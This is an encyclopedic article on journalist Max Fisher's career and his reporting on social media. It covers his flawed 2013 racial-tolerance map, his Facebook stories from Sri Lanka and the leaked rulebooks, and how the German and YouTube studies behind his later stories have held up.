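# Max Fisher: foreign-affairs journalism, reporting on social media and The Chaos Machine

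## Career from The Atlantic to Newpress

Max Fisher is an American journalist who explained foreign affairs to general readers at The Atlantic, The Washington Post, Vox and The New York Times, and then turned to how social media affects societies. He covered that subject in a series of investigations for the Times and a book, *The Chaos Machine* (2022). Researchers still disagree about how much of the harm he describes comes from the platforms. Much of his work turns specialists' studies and data into stories for people who will never read the originals. He was doing this years before he wrote about Facebook or YouTube, and one early attempt failed badly in public.

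### Foreign news for the web

According to Hachette's author page for Max Fisher, he set up several web projects meant to widen the audience for foreign news. He launched the first, an international section for The Atlantic's website, in 2011. The next was WorldViews, a foreign-news blog that The Washington Post opened in October 2012 with Fisher in charge.

*The Cartography of Bullshit*, a hostile article by the New York journalist Siddhartha Mitter published in Africa Is Country in May 2013, listed recent posts from the blog on fried chicken smuggled into Gaza by tunnel, a video of a possibly drunk Czech president, a brawl at Beijing airport and New Zealand's "war on cats". Fisher also ran question-and-answer pieces on places that had suddenly entered the news, such as Chechnya, Mali and the Central African Republic. He liked global opinion surveys too, which he summarised and turned into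 colour-coded maps.

The more serious posts are explanatory journalism, which aims more to give the background and causes of events than to break news. News stories about a long war usually assume that the reader has followed it from the start. Readers who haven't fall further behind with each new story, and may not want to admit it. Fisher wrote "Nine questions about Syria you were too embarrassed to ask" for them, taking basic questions in order. "40 maps that explain the world" provides similar help in pictures, which readers can take in quickly and share.

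Both posts drew many readers. When Fisher left in February 2014, four Post editors named the two titles in a memo to staff, which Poynter, the journalism institute, published. They credited the blog's "large and growing audience" to Fisher's "rare gift for explaining complicated subjects by combining sophistication and accessibility". But editors are generous in farewell memos, and these four gave no traffic figures. A joke that Poynter printed under the memo is perhaps better evidence of how familiar the explainer had become. Tom Gara announced Fisher's move on Twitter in a mock explainer, in which he began by asking what Vox was and went on to trace the news to tribal conflicts dating back centuries. The joke is fair enough, since explainers have to be short and a short answer about a distant place can easily be too simple.

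### The map of racial tolerance

On 15 May 2013 Fisher published a world map that ran from blue for racially tolerant countries to red for intolerant ones. He got the idea from a study by two Swedish economists, Niclas Berggren and Therese Nilsson, of whether economic freedom in a country goes with tolerance of other races and of homosexuals. They measured racial tolerance with one question from the World Values Survey, a long-running poll of attitudes in some eighty countries. The question asks respondents to pick from a list the kinds of people they would not like as neighbours. The share who pick "people of another race" is the country's score, and a higher score means less tolerance. Fisher went back to the survey data, included more countries than the economists had, and mapped the scores.

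The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Scandinavia and much of Latin America were blue, as was Pakistan. India, Jordan, Bangladesh and Hong Kong were the deepest red, and about 72% of respondents in the last two had apparently rejected a neighbour of another race. Fisher suggested that Indonesia and the Philippines scored badly because many groups there compete for influence, and that the Dominican Republic may have done worse than other Latin countries because it borders Haiti. He cautioned that people may lie about their racial views and that the figures for different countries date from different years.

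By 20 May, the post had more than 2,300 comments on the Post's site, 60,000 likes on Facebook and 4,500 tweets, according to *A fascinating map of the world’s most and least racially tolerant countries* (2013), a notice from IFN, the economists' institute in Stockholm, that reused Fisher's headline.

Ashirul Amin, a Bangladeshi doctoral student at Tufts University, found the result for Bangladesh odd and looked up an earlier round of the same survey. In the survey, the share of Bangladeshis who objected to a neighbour of another race rose from 17.3% in 1996 to 71.7% in 2002. That would mean tens of millions of people had changed their minds in six years, but Amin thought young Bangladeshis had, if anything, become more accepting. Amin concluded that someone had swapped "yes" and "no" in the 2002 data.

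Swapping them back gives 100 − 71.7 = 28.3%, the figure in Alex Lo's South China Morning Post column *A sorry truth in faulty racism survey*. The Daily Star's *Painting the Country Red*, the fullest account of Amin's investigation, gives 17.7%, but this looks like a slip, since the same article reports an 11-point rise since 1996 and only 28.3% fits that. Hong Kong's data had the same fault, and Lo puts the true figure there at 26.8%, not the 71.8% used for the map. Ng Chun-hung, the sociologist who had run the Hong Kong part of the survey in 2005, learned of the problem from the news coverage. Lo had just published a scathing column about Hong Kong's racism based on the map, and had to apologise for it.

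Fisher took the error from the data files on the World Values Survey's own website. But IFN pointed out that it did not affect Berggren and Nilsson's results, because they had left Bangladesh and Hong Kong out of their analysis. The wrong figures were for countries Fisher had added, and no journal's reviewers had seen that part of the work. Comparing the figures with the previous survey round would have suggested a mistake, as it did to Amin.

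Mitter thought the problems went well beyond the wrong figures for two countries. Some of the map's data dated from as far back as 1990 and some from the past decade, which Mitter considered enough to rule out a ranking. Other items in the same group of questions gave implausible results. In Iran, 0.9% of respondents objected to a homosexual neighbour in 2000, and 92.4% did in 2007. In Pakistan in 2001, no respondents objected. The list of possible neighbours also varied by country, including Zoroastrians in Iran and witchdoctors in Tanzania, so respondents saw the item about race alongside different groups.

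Mitter's main objection is that "race" means different things in different countries. Societies draw racial lines in different places and attach different weight to them, whereas a heavy drinker is more or less the same thing everywhere. An Indian and a Swede who answer the item are in effect answering different questions, yet the map put both on one scale. If that is right, no correction to the data could have made the comparison valid, and the objection counts against the two economists as much as against Fisher. The Daily Star added that people hide racism from interviewers where it is a strong taboo, which makes those countries look more tolerant than they are. Some of the blue on the map may therefore show only that Westerners have learned what not to say. Fisher's first caveat had touched on this, but it did little for the many people who saw only the map.

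Steve Saideman, a political scientist at Carleton University in Canada, was friendlier. The Daily Star quotes him calling the graphic "interesting and provocative but not conclusive", and adds that other questions, such as whether people would let their child marry someone of another race or would hire such a person, might have produced a very different map. On 22 May he discussed a related post by Fisher on ethnic diversity in Political Violence at Glance's *Comparative Xenophobia Part II* (2013). Saideman called himself a big fan of Fisher's infographics and wished he could explain the fractionalization index as well as Fisher had.

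That index is the chance that two people picked at random from a country belong to different ethnic groups. If each group's share of the population is *p*, the index is 1 minus the sum of all the *p*². Two equal groups give 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and a hundred equal groups give 0.99. Saideman accepted the index as a description of diversity but objected that scholars had used it to test whether ethnicity leads to war, when there is little reason to expect more diversity to mean more conflict. Tanzania has over a hundred groups and has seen very little fighting, perhaps because no group is large enough to dominate. Conflict may be more likely in the middle of the scale, where a few large groups threaten one another. Saideman thought the one consistent finding was that conflict is more common where groups live in separate territories. A reader soon tested the idea about the middle of the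 scale against standard civil-war data and reported no evidence for it, a sign that the research Fisher was trying to explain in a blog post was unsettled.

Accounts of Fisher's response differ somewhat. By Mitter's account, Fisher engaged with Saideman on Twitter but dismissed others, remarking that readers from red countries were "much more likely to say they doubt the methodology". Mitter had put many of these objections to Fisher directly, got no answer and then found that Fisher had blocked the account, which may have coloured Mitter's view. The Daily Star reported that about a week after publication Fisher's post carried a note thanking Amin, with a link to the analysis, and that Bangladesh had changed from crimson to what the paper called a dirty pink. Lo also reported that the Post had issued a correction. Fisher summarised some of Saideman's points in a follow-up post.

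Fisher fixed the figures and credited the person who had found the fault. Africa Is a Country had asked him to withdraw the comparison, but he did not. Mitter thought the failure was typical of foreign-affairs blogging, which involves little reporting or editing and in which writers tend to repeat their sources' errors without noticing them. Mitter has a point, but the same quick, public medium let a doctoral student overturn a Washington Post map within days. An error in a printed atlas would probably have taken longer to correct.

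### Vox and The New York Times

Fisher's last day at the Post was 21 February 2014. He left to join Ezra Klein, who had run the Post's policy blog and was starting a site with Vox Media. HuffPost called the site an "explanatory journalism venture". Klein said he and his co-founders wanted to know why the internet had not made news organisations better at supplying context along with new information. WorldViews had tried to supply that context for foreign news, and Vox was to do the same for all subjects.

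Fisher was one of Vox's founding editors. By May 2015 he was its content director, according to Poynter (2015), an account of how Vox reorganised its politics coverage. His job evidently extended beyond foreign affairs, since the same account lists him among several editors and reporters who worked together on an article about eleven defining moments in Hillary Clinton's career.

In 2016 he moved to The New York Times, where he and Amanda Taub wrote The Interpreter, a column and weekly newsletter that used social science to explain world events. Hachette describes the column's purpose as "exploring the ideas and context behind major world events", a description that also fits WorldViews. At the Times, however, Fisher also reported from abroad, on five continents according to Hachette, and the newsletter was advertised as including original reporting as well as analysis.

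Fisher began covering social media at the Times, where his work included reporting from Sri Lanka and a story on Facebook's leaked rulebooks. According to Hachette Book Group's *Max Fisher*, he contributed to a series on social media that was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize in 2019. This reporting relies on a few terms. A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user sees. Engagement means the clicks, comments, shares and viewing time that platforms measure and try to increase. Content moderation covers a platform's rules on what users may post and their enforcement.

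Fisher had left the Times by March 2023, although publisher biographies from Hachette's New Zealand and American arms both describe the job in the present tense. On the 26th of that month, Crooked Media, a podcast company whose founders include the former Obama speechwriter Jon Favreau, introduced him as a former Times reporter and its "newest team member" in *The End of Big Tech as We Know It* (2023), an episode of Favreau's podcast *Offline*. They discussed what the show's notes call "AI hysteria", a possible ban on TikTok, and whether the big technology companies were past their prime. Fisher became a recurring contributor to the podcast, providing commentary, segments and some interviews.

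### The Bigger Picture and Newpress

Fisher now hosts *The Bigger Picture* on YouTube. The show was running by February 2026, when its parent company, Newpress, opened a membership site. Net Influencer's *Journalist & YouTube Creator Johnny Harris Launches Algorithm-Free Journalism Platform Newpress* lists it at the time alongside Johnny Harris's channel, Sam Ellis's *Search Party* and Christophe Haubursin's *Tunnel Vision*. Circle's *Newpress*, a listing for the membership site, correctly calls Fisher a former Times columnist.

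Harris, who once made videos for Vox, founded the company with his wife, Iz Harris. He describes its output as "not breaking news" but in-depth journalism "that teaches you how the world works", so Fisher is again in the same line of work as in 2012, now on video. Newpress owns all four channels, which is unusual on YouTube, where presenters commonly own theirs. It pays each journalist a salary plus a share of revenue, according to Press Publish's *Johnny Harris Launches Algorithm-Free News Site*. In return, the journalists get editors, producers and animators, and the company handles hiring and sales. Tubefilter's *Johnny Harris is one of YouTube’s premier creator-journalists* likens Newpress to a video version of the newsletter service Substack. The comparison is loose, because a writer who leaves Substack keeps the publication and the mailing list, while Fisher would presumably have to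 leave the channel behind.

Newpress makes money from advertising, sponsorship and members. Anyone can join the site free, suggest stories and offer expertise. Members who pay $5 a month, or $60 a year, also get extra material, early ad-free videos and live question sessions. Harris calls the site "algorithm-free" and argues that distribution by algorithm has pushed journalism toward engagement and away from substance. Fisher had been making a version of that argument for years. But the label applies only to the membership site, and the shows still go out on YouTube. Fisher therefore relies for viewers on a recommendation system he has spent much of his career criticising, and part of his pay depends on the revenue.

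Newpress raised $12 million in October 2026 in a round led by Emerson Collective and Glick Family Investments, and it wants to expand from four channels to between 12 and 16, according to Press Publish's *Johnny and Iz Harris’ $12M Plan to Reinvent News* (2026). The four channels have about 10 million subscribers in total. Harris's channel has about 8 million of these, which leaves Fisher, Ellis and Haubursin with roughly 2 million together. The company has also hired Bill Owens, who ran the CBS programme *60 Minutes* until he resigned in April 2025 over a loss of editorial independence. Lindsay (2026), in *‘60 Minutes’ Vet Bill Owens Joins Newpress as Executive Producer*, called it Owens's first venture since leaving the programme. Owens starts on 1 March 2027. Harris told Press Publish that the company wants Owens to help it recruit the right people and keep its standards up, which Harris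 expects to get harder as it adds shows.

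## Reporting from Sri Lanka and from Facebook's leaked rules

Fisher told Walt Hickey, in *Numlock Sunday*, that he used to think of social media platforms as "just websites", a subject for technology and business reporters. The 2016 American election gave him some doubts. About a year later he went to Myanmar to report on the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and people there kept bringing up things they had seen on Facebook. On other trips he heard similar stories on a smaller scale, such as a village that turned violent over an online rumour. In early 2018 he began a series for the Times on why this kept happening. He relied on academic studies for the stories on Germany and Brazil, and on witnesses and documents for those on Sri Lanka and, later, Facebook's internal rules.

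### From a rumour in Ampara to riots in Kandy

In April 2018 Taub and Fisher published "Where Countries Are Tinderboxes and Facebook Is a Match", which reconstructed that spring's anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka. Sinhalese Buddhists make up about 70% of the country's people and Muslims about 10%. The reporters interviewed officials, victims and ordinary users, and concluded that Facebook's newsfeed had been central to "nearly every step from rumor to killing".

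The rumour was that Muslims were secretly sterilising the Sinhalese. *Facebook Accused of Ignoring Government Warnings Before Mob Violence in Sri Lanka* (Morris, 2018) describes a version on Facebook in which police had seized 23,000 sterilisation pills from a Muslim pharmacist in Ampara, a town in the east. On 26 February a Sinhalese customer at a small Muslim restaurant there found a lump in his food and took it for one of these pills. A. L. Farsith, who was at the till, spoke Tamil and only a little Sinhala. His own account appeared in the Sunday Observer's *Tension in Ampara after fake ‘sterilization pills’ controversy* on 4 March 2018, well before the Times story. He said he had never heard the Sinhala word for the pills and was afraid for his life, "so I just nodded and said yes".

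A mob beat him, wrecked the restaurant and set fire to a mosque. A phone video of the incident appeared in a Facebook group called the Buddhist Information Center. Quartz reported that the video spread and stoked anger at Muslims elsewhere. Sri Lanka's Government Analyst later found that the lump was starch, according to the Sunday Observer's *No such thing as ‘sterilization pills’* (2018). The Sri Lanka office of the United Nations population agency (UNFPA) and the World Health Organization said jointly that no known pill can make a person permanently sterile.

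The worst riots, in the central district of Kandy, also had a local trigger. Several Muslim men had beaten a Sinhalese truck driver in a road-rage incident, and he died in hospital. BuzzFeed News' *We Had To Stop Facebook*, a separate investigation, found no sign that the men had picked him for his ethnicity, but anti-Muslim campaigners used the case to call for violence. On 5 March one campaigner, Amith Weerasinghe, who had more than 150,000 Facebook followers, filmed himself in the town of Digana. He told his followers that Muslims had "completely taken over" and urged local Sinhalese to wake up. That week hundreds of men burned Muslim shops and homes in the area. The government declared a state of emergency, sent in troops and blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Facebook later reported two dead and ten injured, while the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported three dead.

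Parts of this chain are much better supported than others. Weerasinghe's video is dated and names the place where the burning followed. It is harder to know why a customer in Ampara thought that a lump of starch was a pill. Gizmodo Australia wrote that he had "almost certainly" got the idea from a viral Facebook meme, but that is a guess, and he could have heard such a common rumour from a neighbour. Facebook's later account linked the video of Farsith to the Ampara attack, but the video cannot have started it, because it shows a frightened man already facing the mob. It may well have helped to spread the violence from there.

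### What officials had asked of Facebook

In October 2017, months before the riots, Sri Lankan officials had asked Facebook to police hate speech better, hire more moderators who read Sinhala and give the authorities a direct contact. According to Morris's summary of the Times story, Facebook told them that its tool for reporting posts would be enough. Researchers at the Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank in Colombo, used the tool to report posts such as "Kill all Muslims, don't even save an infant", and Facebook nearly always answered that the post broke no rule. About 25 jobs for Sinhala-speaking moderators had been unfilled since June 2017.

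Other newsrooms found much the same. BuzzFeed News traced the warnings back to 2013, and officials and campaigners told it that Facebook had just two moderators who spoke Sinhala in March 2018. The Centre for Policy Alternatives had published a study of 20 hate groups on Facebook in 2014, with links, and 16 were still there at the end of March 2018. The Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook took six days to reject a complaint about a post much like the one above. It also reported that Facebook suspended the account of Jeevanee Kariyawasam, a lawyer who had complained on Facebook that the company was not blocking people who incited violence. Facebook restored the account within a day.

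These reports all draw on the same think tank, but anyone could check whether a group listed in 2014 was still online. The officials are less reliable sources because they had their own failures to explain, and critics told the Los Angeles Times that the government was using Facebook as a scapegoat. The Muslim Council of Sri Lanka said it had given police a disc of hate speech and incendiary videos the year before, and that the police never acted on it. Two people in Digana showed BuzzFeed News videos of police standing by as mobs filled the streets.

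Facebook said at the time that it had clear rules against hate speech and incitement and removed such content "as soon as we're made aware of it". That hardly answered the complaint that people had made the company aware of posts and it had left them up. But once the government blocked Facebook, officials from the company's regional office in India flew to Colombo and promised to remove hate speech in local languages faster, and the government lifted the block. Facebook also announced an independent assessment of its role in the country.

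### The assessment and the apology

The consultancy Article One did the work in August and September 2018. It interviewed 29 organisations and experts and sat in on focus groups that Facebook ran with 150 users. Sissons and Warofka (2020) write in *An Update on Facebook's Human Rights Work in Asia and Around the World* that Facebook paid for the work but Article One kept editorial control.

Article One's *Assessing the Human Rights Impact of the Facebook Platform in Sri Lanka* (2018) firmly concludes that Facebook responded slowly to the problem and failed to remove content that broke its own rules in good time. Most of the organisations had tried to raise misuse of the platform with Facebook, some as early as 2009, and many said it had hardly responded until the 2018 block. The report is more cautious about violence, saying that the platform "contributed to spreading rumors and hate speech,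 which may have led to" violence offline. It adds that algorithms designed to drive engagement, which Facebook had since phased out, had "potentially exacerbated" the harm.

The assessment supports the Times story on the ignored warnings with Article One's own interviews. Its support on the violence is much weaker, because Article One cites the Times story itself for the claim that rumours on Facebook may have contributed. Most of the people consulted, including Sri Lankan human rights advocates, also defended Facebook as valuable to the country if the company managed it properly.

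Facebook released the summary in May 2020. In a statement that NDTV reported, it deplored the "misuse" of its platform and then said, "We recognize, and apologize for, the very real human rights impacts that resulted." So the company apologised for the results of its users' actions without accepting that its product had caused the riots.

By September 2018 Facebook had 57 moderators covering Sri Lanka. Facebook's *Sri Lanka Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2020), its formal response, lists software to detect hate speech in Sinhala and a new policy of removing rumours that could lead to imminent physical harm. Facebook also began showing people fewer of the messages that users had reshared many times, and WhatsApp began letting users pass on a highly forwarded message to only one chat, which the company said reduced the spread of such messages by 70%. These limits on how content spreads suggest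 that Facebook had come to see the problem as more than a shortage of moderators. It rejected a proposal for AI that would predict when online hate might trigger violence, as possibly beyond anyone's technical ability.

### How much violence would have happened anyway

Witnesses can establish that a rumour spread, that a mob gathered and that officials had asked for help, but not what would have happened in Sri Lanka without Facebook. Amnesty International (2021) traces repeated violence against the country's Muslim and Tamil minorities back to the 1880s, with the state at times among the perpetrators. Anti-Muslim riots killed four people in 2014, but hate groups were already on Facebook by then, so the riots are a poor comparison for violence without it.

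The block in March 2018 didn't work well enough to serve as even a rough experiment. The Times estimated that three million people got around it with VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and the researcher Yudhanjaya Wijeratne told BuzzFeed News that Facebook use stayed at about its January and February level. Any calm that followed could just as well have come from the troops and the arrests.

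How the reporters chose their cases adds to the difficulty. Fisher explained on Twitter, in a passage that NextDraft's *Matchbook* reproduced, that they had "looked for cases where Facebook could be linked to instances of violence" that would not otherwise have occurred, and found them everywhere. Such a search finds places that had both rumours and riots but misses towns where people read the same posts and did nothing. Without those towns, there is no way to tell how much the posts raised the risk of violence. The interviews also cannot show how much the recommendation algorithm spread the rumours and how much people did by passing them on. Some of the rumours spread on WhatsApp, where users forward messages to one another and no algorithm ranks a newsfeed.

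Fisher argues that Facebook worsened hatred that already existed. He likes to quote a Sri Lankan official who told him, "The germs are ours, but Facebook is the wind." In the interview with Hickey he used the line to answer companies that blame polarisation on a country's history. If a product worsens the problem "by 10 percent, by 30 percent, by 70 percent, whatever the number is", he said, that is significant. He is right that a cause needn't be the only one to matter, but the number makes a large difference. If Facebook raised violence by 10%, about nine-tenths of it would have happened anyway (1 ÷ 1.1), compared with about three-fifths if the increase was 70% (1 ÷ 1.7). His Sri Lankan reporting doesn't help to choose between these figures, and it gives little support to his remark in the same interview that social media had "basically blown up the entire country".

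A journalist who had worked at a Sri Lankan newspaper made a related complaint in the Columbia Journalism Review after the country's 2019 bombings, when the government blocked social media again. The journalist wrote that Western reporters far from Sri Lanka can easily treat its violence as "another data point in their ongoing battle against Facebook". The journalist had learned through social media that a political party had seized the newspaper and forced out an editor.

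### The leaked rulebooks

The Sri Lanka reporting led to Fisher's next large story about Facebook, which was based on its leaked moderation rulebooks. News reports at the time, such as SiliconANGLE's *Facebook’s moderation rulebook has issues, according to report* (2018), described the source as a disgruntled Facebook employee. Fisher later wrote in *How Big Tech’s Obsession With Engagement Destabilized Society*, an extract from *The Chaos Machine*, that the source, whom he calls Jacob, was a contractor at an outsourcing firm that moderated posts for Facebook. Jacob had sent warnings to his superiors and heard nothing back. The stories on Sri Lanka and similar places convinced him that the trouble he saw on his screen was real, so he wrote a program to copy the rulebooks out of his office and remove anything that could identify him. Fisher received more than 1,400 pages.

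The Times published the results on 27 December 2018, reporting that young engineers and lawyers met over breakfast to decide the rules. WCCB Charlotte's *FB Has Secret Rule Book For Political Speech* reported that Facebook then sent the rules to moderators, many at outside companies, who had about ten seconds to consider each post. Fisher writes that the guides had grown to hundreds of confusing and often contradictory pages, and that some of the most important, on terrorist recruitment and elections, contained typos, factual errors and obvious loopholes.

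Two of the errors the Times identified supported opposite complaints about Facebook, that it removed too much and that it removed too little. In India, Facebook had mistakenly told moderators to flag comments critical of religion for possible removal, an instruction that The Stream's *LEAKED* singled out as censorship. In Myanmar, a paperwork error had allowed an extremist group to stay on the platform. Both complaints fit the view of the source, who, according to SiliconANGLE, thought the company had "too much power, with too little oversight".

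Facebook (2018) replied the next day in *Facts About Content Review on Facebook*, saying the rules were no secret because it had published its internal guidelines earlier that year. It described the breakfast meeting as a global forum, held every two weeks, that included experts on human rights, terrorism and hate groups as well as engineers and lawyers, and said it had started to publish the minutes. It also said its roughly 15,000 reviewers had no quotas, did not earn more for handling more posts, and did not need to rely on Google Translate. Facebook said it had designated the Myanmar group, Ma Ba Tha, as a hate organisation in April 2018, six months before the Times first contacted it, and had been removing the group's content since. It conceded that "one outdated training deck" had been circulating.

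Both accounts of Myanmar could be true, since headquarters may have banned the group in April while some moderators kept using old slides that contradicted the ban. How much this mattered depends on how many moderators used those slides and what they left up, and Facebook gave no figures. The concession also weakens Facebook's point about secrecy, because users who look up a published rule cannot tell that moderators are using a different one. In its rebuttal, Facebook did not dispute that the files were genuine or mention the India instruction.

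Documents are better evidence than memory of what a rule said, but poor evidence of how often moderators followed it. The leaked files are also little help with the question that interested Fisher most, because they cover what moderators should remove, while other systems decide what users see. Jacob's team sensed that the more incendiary a post was, the further the platforms spread it. But moderators spend their days reviewing posts that users have reported, so they would see a lot of incendiary material whatever the algorithm did.

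Fisher took the question to Facebook's headquarters, where the company let him interview a dozen or so policy staff. He found them candid and well informed about terrorists and hackers who misused the platform. When he asked about dangers from the platform itself, he writes, "it would be like a mental wall went up". The head of global policy told him that the types of abuse were not new and that the difference was social media's "amplification power". Fisher thought this answer strangely incomplete from a company whose product depends on choosing what to amplify.

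### The 2019 Pulitzer entry

The Pulitzer finalist entry that Fisher's publisher mentions was in National Reporting. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* (2019) credits it to the staff of The New York Times, with contributions from Carole Cadwalladr of The Guardian and The Observer, and does not name Fisher. The citation honours reporting on how Facebook and other technology firms "allowed the spread of misinformation and failed to protect consumer privacy". According to the citation, these failures let the British company Cambridge Analytica steal private data on 50 million people, which then helped Donald Trump's campaign. The staff of The Wall Street Journal won the prize for stories on Trump's secret payoffs to two women.

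The Pulitzer site lists the entry's eight pieces only by date. One is dated 22 April 2018, which fits the Sri Lanka story Fisher wrote with Taub. The latest is dated 19 December, eight days before the rulebook story came out, so the Sri Lanka story was probably Fisher's only article in the entry.

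## Reporting built on academic studies, and how those studies have fared

In 2018 and 2019, Fisher and Taub based three stories, one about Facebook in Germany and two about YouTube, on data covering thousands of towns or thousands of recommendations. Such data might help show how much violence or extremism there would have been without the platforms, which Fisher could not learn from witnesses and leaked files.

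### Attacks on refugees in Germany

The Times published "Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany, New Research Suggests" on 21 August 2018. Taub and Fisher reported from Altena, a town with more attacks on refugees than most, and took their main evidence from a working paper by Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, doctoral students at the University of Warwick. The most widely repeated statistic was that attacks rose by about 50% where Facebook use per person was one standard deviation above the national average. The New Republic repeated it in "A new study links Facebook use to racial violence" and wrote that the researchers had found "one common link" in 3,335 cases of violence.

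The research was narrower than that. Two German organisations, the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and Pro Asyl, had logged the 3,335 incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. Two-thirds were property damage, 534 were assaults and 225 were arsons. Nobody outside Facebook knew how many people used it in each town, so the researchers measured a town's exposure by the number of residents, per head of population, who were active on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party opposed to immigration. In a later draft, *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) report that they could identify where 39,632 of the 93,806 people active on the page lived. To track the national mood, they counted the posts on the page each week that contained the word *Flüchtling* (refugee).

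They then asked whether, in weeks with more of these posts, attacks rose more in towns with more users of the page. Leaving out the control variables, the equation is:

attacks per refugee = β × (page users per head × refugee posts that week) + town effect + week effect

The town effect removes permanent differences between towns, such as a long-standing neo-Nazi scene, and the week effect removes anything that raised attacks across the whole country at once, so β measures what is left. To show how large β is, Müller and Schwarz compared Bochum and Hannover, two cities one standard deviation apart in page users, in a quiet week and in a week with about 123 more refugee posts. The gap between the cities grew by 0.013 attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers. They put the increase at 35%, relative to an average of 0.038 across all towns and weeks.

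The sentence in the Times was less precise. It described activity on one far-right page as "per-person Facebook use" and left out the condition that these were weeks of heavy posting about refugees. The number was probably also out of date. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* reports that it was 50% in an earlier version of the paper and 35% in the latest. Morris (2018), in *Massive Study Finds Facebook Linked to Higher Rate of Hate Crimes*, noted that the researchers had updated their draft on the day the Times story appeared, so Taub and Fisher may well have used the old one.

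Further down, they did report a more useful figure, that the effect accounted for one-tenth of all anti-refugee violence. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), the most detailed of the early attacks on the study, suggested starting with it. The 50% figure compares some places with others, while the one-tenth figure is an estimate for the whole country, or roughly 330 of the 3,335 incidents.

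### Why the internet outages mattered

A correlation like this could arise even if Facebook caused none of the attacks, because towns with many AfD page users may contain more people who are ready to attack refugees when refugees are in the news. Müller and Schwarz tried to rule this out by using internet outages, which were fairly common in Germany and could last for days. A fault at a local provider has nothing to do with refugees. If Facebook helps turn anger into attacks, the extra attacks in high-use towns should disappear during an outage, whereas they should continue if Facebook activity only reflects the anger.

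They found 313 cases in which a town had a severe internet outage in a given week. During those weeks, the link between posts and attacks disappeared, and attacks were about 70% below average. Eight nationwide Facebook outages had a similar effect. Posts and comments from the towns that lost internet access also fell, so people were not making up for the lost connection by using their phones.

The design is clever, but the part that uses internet outages rests on very few events. The data cover 3,335 incidents in 4,466 towns over 111 weeks, or 495,726 town-weeks, an average of 0.0067 incidents per town-week. At that rate, the 313 town-weeks with outages would have had about two incidents if the internet had been working normally, so the result depends heavily on a couple of attacks that did not occur. Müller and Schwarz drew 500 random sets of fake outages, and 97% of them gave a weaker result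 than the real ones. That makes luck unlikely, though not very unlikely. A looser definition of an outage, covering more than 1,200 town-weeks, gave similar results, which is more reassuring. Marginal Revolution pointed out that in the 2018 draft, outages on their own had no consistent effect on attacks.

Another criticism came from the technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Marginal Revolution quotes. He noticed that the largest spike in both posts and attacks followed the New Year's Eve assaults in Cologne, which could have caused both. The week effect controls for that only if the news angered every town equally. Müller and Schwarz answered that AfD voting did not predict the same pattern once they had accounted for AfD page users, and that β fell only from 0.369 to 0.285 when they added all their controls. This helps their case, but people who comment on a party's page may be angrier than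 people who only vote for it.

Most of the mockery was about the study's use of Nutella Germany's Facebook page. The researchers had also counted people active on that page as a nonpolitical measure of Facebook use, to find people who used the site for reasons unrelated to refugees, and they got much the same result. Techdirt suggested that on this evidence eating Nutella might lead to violence, which misses the purpose of the check. The researchers located only 21,915 Nutella users, about five per town, but a measure this crude would normally hide a real correlation more often than it created a false one.

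Dean Eckles, a statistician at MIT, found it suspicious that every robustness check in the paper supported its thesis, since such checks should show where a result does not hold. Techdirt also listed Jonas Kaiser, a Harvard researcher, among the sceptics. A year later, he was a source for Taub and Fisher's stories on YouTube.

Müller and Schwarz's study passed peer review and was published in the Journal of the European Economic Association in 2021 as *Fanning the flames of hate*. Its main finding is still that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicts more crimes against refugees in towns that use social media more. The 2019 abstract had said that outages "fully undo" the correlation, but the published abstract omits that phrase. Müller and Schwarz now call social media a possible "propagation mechanism" for violence.

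The two economists later found something similar in the United States using a quite different method. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023) used Twitter's early popularity among people at the 2007 South by Southwest festival, which gave some counties more Twitter users for reasons that had little to do with later politics. Counties with higher use had a sizeable increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries. Taub and Fisher reported on the research early and were careless with the number, but the research has held up better than its critics expected.

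Neither study measured what any algorithm recommended, so the findings don't show that Facebook's algorithm was to blame. An outage cuts off everything at once, including the groups and messages people can use to arrange an attack, as they might once have used the telephone. Marginal Revolution considered this loss of coordination the more likely explanation, since a few days offline is unlikely to cure anyone of racism.

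### Following YouTube's recommendations

The YouTube stories dealt directly with the algorithm. Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch, working with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted to know where YouTube led people in Brazil. They programmed a server to open a video, follow the recommendations beside it, and repeat this thousands of times, building what Gizmodo Australia called a sort of map.

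Kaiser, Rauchfleisch and Córdova (2021) set out the procedure in more detail in *Fighting Zika With Honey*, a later study of health videos. Using a server in Brazil, they searched YouTube for "Zika", took the top 450 results, collected the ten videos recommended with each, and then did the same for those, which gave them 20,499 usable videos. The most prominent were largely accurate, but false cures and conspiracy theories were more common among the less prominent ones, often only a few clicks away.

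The server was not logged in and had no viewing history, so it recorded what YouTube suggests to a new viewer. It could not show what YouTube suggests based on someone's viewing history, which suggestions people follow, or what they think afterwards.

These gaps matter little for the first story, published in June 2019. While working on Brazil, the team noticed that recommendations starting from sexually themed videos could lead, step by step, to home videos of young children in swimwear that families had posted innocently. One, of two ten-year-olds in a pool, had nearly half a million views, according to Android Authority. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2019), in *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole*, concluded that the recommendations had created a community of sexually suggestive channels. The algorithm did harm by gathering children's videos and delivering them to people who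 had been watching sexual content, whether or not it changed any viewer's mind.

YouTube replied in *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families*. It said that the vast majority of such videos broke no rule, that it had disabled comments on tens of millions of videos featuring minors, and that it was limiting recommendations of those that showed minors "in risky situations". When the Times first raised the problem, the company removed several videos and the recommendations changed, though YouTube denied having changed them on purpose. It refused to stop recommending videos of children altogether, telling the Times that recommendations are "the biggest traffic driver" and that creators depend on them, according to KCUR's *Hawley Seeks To Bar YouTube From Recommending Videos Featuring Minors* (2019). Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri announced a bill to ban such recommendations. A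 company that can reduce a kind of recommendation within days of a reporter's call has some control over it, even if, as YouTube says, its algorithm keeps learning.

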